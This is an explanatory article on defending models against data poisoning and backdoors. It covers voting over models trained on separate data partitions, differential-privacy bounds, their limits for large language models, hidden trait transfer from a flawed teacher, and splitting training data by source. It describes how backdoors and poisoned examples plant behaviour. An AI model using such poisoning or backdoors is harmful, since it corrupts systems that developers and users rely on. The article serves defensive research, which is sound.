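Suppose that a developer trains 101 models, and that 80 of them label a picture "cat" and 21 label it "dog". An attacker who adds or removes one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one model. At worst, that model switches from "cat" to "dog", which cuts the lead by two. After 29 such changes the vote is still at least 51 to 50 for "cat", but a 30th could reverse it. In general, if the top answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer can withstand

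(n₁ − n₂)/2

additions or removals, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong in a different part. The 29 additions or removals therefore correspond to only 14 alterations, unless every altered example stays in its original part.

The developer does not need a clean dataset to use this result. If the data already contains up to 29 planted examples, the answer is the same as it would have been without them. The guarantee also covers backdoors, even if the developer doesn't know the trigger, because the developer counts the votes on each input as it arrives, with any trigger already in it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data.

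Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images still had a correct and guaranteed label.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
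| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

The number of changes the guarantee covers can never exceed half the number of models, so more protection requires more models, each trained on less data. This hardly affects accuracy on the digits, which are easy to classify. On the photographs, protection against nine changes lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points from the roughly 95% that a modern network reaches when trained on the whole set.

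This trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of bad examples any method can withstand is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs. If that is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible, and stronger guarantees will have to come from models that learn from less data. One of Levine and Feizi's results fits the conjecture. When they assumed that an attacker could change only the labels, all 1,000 models could safely share what a network had learned from the unlabelled photographs. Accuracy rose from 45% to 89%, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

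More recent work extends the guarantees to other kinds of attack, but on the same small images. Rose and Oprea train each model on a random sample of the data and add noise to the images. With 2% of the training data poisoned, they could guarantee correct answers on over 45% of images of ones and sevens, even if the test image contained a trigger. An earlier method that used only noise could not guarantee any correct answers at that level of poisoning. But Rose and Oprea's guarantee holds only if the attacker changes each image slightly, and their method requires training 10,000 models for digits and 1,000 for photographs.

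### A limit on each example's influence

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing anything about the individuals in its training data. When training averages the parameter updates from different examples, the usual version shrinks any update above a set limit and adds random noise to the total, so no single example has much effect on the trained model.

Write A(D) for the model that training produces from dataset D, as before. Training is differentially private with parameter ε if

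P(A(D) is in B) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) is in B)

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set B of possible models. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that differentially private training also defends against poisoning. Changing one example multiplies the probability of any given training outcome by at most e^ε, so an attacker who changes k examples can multiply it by at most e^(kε).

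Suppose B is the set of unacceptable models, and training on clean data produces one of them once in a million runs. If ε is 0.1, ten bad examples can raise that probability by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.7, to 2.7 in a million, which is still very safe. For 250 bad examples, enough to plant a simple backdoor, the factor is e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰. The upper bound on the probability is then about 72,000, and since no probability exceeds 1, the guarantee rules nothing out. Keeping the factor at 2.7 for 250 examples would require an ε of 0.004, and therefore much more noise.

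In Ma and colleagues' experiments on small models, the protection weakened as the number of bad examples grew, but more slowly than the formula allows. The formula may overestimate the harm, or the experiments may not have included the strongest attack. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates tighter limits, partly by treating added and removed examples separately. Its experiments also use only images of digits and small photographs, and its method requires training many models to estimate how often each answer would occur.

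### Language models

Guarantees of both kinds are still far from practical for large language models. Ghitu and Wicker built the most advanced voting system, for an agent that chooses which software tool to use. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, each on 100 of 50,000 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different tool, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 models. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But running all 500 copies on one processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

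Ordinary text is harder to protect than a choice from a list. Models can word the same answer in many ways, which splits the vote, and a change to one token affects all the tokens after it. When Ghitu and Wicker split a preference dataset among 20 models, a standard vote could guarantee only about the first six tokens of a response against one changed example, and on average less than one token against nine. Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee more when they only needed to rule out a particular harmful reply, but someone has to specify that reply in advance.

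All 500 copies also started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model had a backdoor, every copy could inherit it, and all 500 could vote for the bad answer.

Extending the guarantee to pretraining would mean pretraining every voter separately. A guarantee against 250 added documents requires at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Google trained its Gemma 2 27B model on 13 trillion tokens. Splitting that data 501 ways would leave about 26 billion tokens per model, and the developer would have to run all 501 to produce each token of an answer.

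In practice, voting probably protects much better than the guarantee suggests, because the guarantee assumes that one bad document is enough to control a model. If controlling each model took 250 bad documents, the number that worked in the gibberish experiments, an attacker would have to get about 63,000 into the right parts to control 251 of the 501 models. Ghitu and Wicker also tested a known attack that altered 10% of the preference data, far more than their guarantee covers. It succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models but at most 6% against the vote.

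Differential privacy has been used in pretraining, but with a guarantee designed for privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters that was trained this way from the start. Its ε is 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the guarantee allows 250 bad sequences to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e⁵⁰⁰, a number with 218 digits. The guarantee also allows a tiny extra probability, δ, which grows with the number of bad sequences. Under the standard formula, given in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), δ passes 1 at 13 sequences, and the guarantee then sets no limit at all. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, so two bad documents could be enough to reach that point. More careful calculations can give a better limit for a handful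 of sequences, but not for 250.

The training method also made the model much less capable. Sinha and colleagues compare the model to ordinary models from about five years earlier. It answered 11% of the questions on a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size.

### When every example is slightly bad

Both guarantees hold only if few examples are bad. If a flawed teacher wrote the whole dataset, every example is bad by a tiny amount.

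Suppose we take a large set of number lists generated by a teacher model that loves owls and split it at random among 101 models. Every part has the same faint regularities because all the lists come from the same teacher. If the parts are large enough to transfer the preference, all 101 models acquire it and vote for owls. The method then gives its strongest possible guarantee, that no 50 additions or removals could change the answer, even though the answer reflects the teacher's preference. Very small parts might not transfer the preference, but they might not teach the models anything useful either.

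Differential privacy doesn't solve this problem either. With 10,000 bad examples and an ε of 0.1, its guarantee allows those examples together to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰⁰. The method is designed to limit what a model learns from any one example while still letting it learn what many examples have in common, including a trait that runs through the whole dataset.

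If the developer knows what the trait is, other training methods can help. Egan and colleagues mention inoculation prompting, which adds to the training examples an instruction that brings out the trait. But a developer who doesn't suspect the teacher won't know which instruction to add.

### Splitting by source

A developer who knows where the data came from can train a separate model on each source's data and have the models vote. Suppose 101 suppliers provide data for the same task, each from a different teacher. A flawed teacher can affect only one vote, no matter how many examples it wrote. If the vote is 80 to 21, corrupting all the data from any 29 suppliers cannot change the answer. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) proves a similar guarantee for models that many participants train together without sharing their data. Each voting model learns from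 a random group of participants, and the guarantee is based on the number of malicious participants instead of the number of bad examples.

Keeping the sources apart has a theoretical advantage. An older result shows that if an attacker can corrupt 10% of the examples in a single dataset, no learning method can guarantee an error below about 11%, however large the dataset is. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that if the attacker instead corrupts 10% of the sources, or any share below half, a suitable method can get as close as desired to the best possible error, provided each source supplies enough data. Merging the sources first removes this advantage, even if the developer then uses a robust training method on the combined data.

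However, the proof assumes that all the honest sources draw their examples from the same distribution. Real suppliers specialise. If only one supplier covers tax law, the other 100 models will outvote the one trained on its examples.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested a version of this idea on language models. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each source, then use the copies jointly to generate new answers, one token at a time. Under the stricter of their two main rules, a token's score can differ from the original model's only if fine-tuning moved the token's probability in the same direction in every copy, and then only by the smallest of those changes. They then train a fresh student model on the resulting answers, so the developer needs to run only one model afterwards.

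In one experiment, two data sources both taught a student model to end its answers with a joke. One source also contained number lists from a teacher model that preferred pandas, and the other contained lists from a teacher that preferred eagles. The student added the joke to 86% of its answers, while its preference for the two animals rose by a total of only 0.55 percentage points. In a second experiment, four sources all taught the student to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also contained bad medical advice. The students classified about 87% of requests correctly and gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of their answers to medical questions. In both experiments, students trained on the pooled data showed more of the unwanted behaviour.

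These results come without a guarantee, and requiring every source to agree can also remove behavior worth keeping. When one of the four sources did not teach the joke, this rule removed it completely. Requiring only three sources to agree restored the joke but also let through more bad medical advice. With one bad source, 1 of 80 answers was bad, and with three bad sources, 36 of 80 were.

Narang and colleagues built their sources themselves and have not shown that independent suppliers would differ enough for the method to work. They also warn that one actor can pose as several sources. Honest suppliers can create the same problem by accident. If 60 of the 101 suppliers had bought data generated by models descended from the same flawed coding assistant, they could win the vote, even though each is a separate company with its own signature. The developer therefore has to count sources by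 the models and people that produced the data. Splitting web text by site would not be enough, because the same chatbot may have written pages on thousands of sites.
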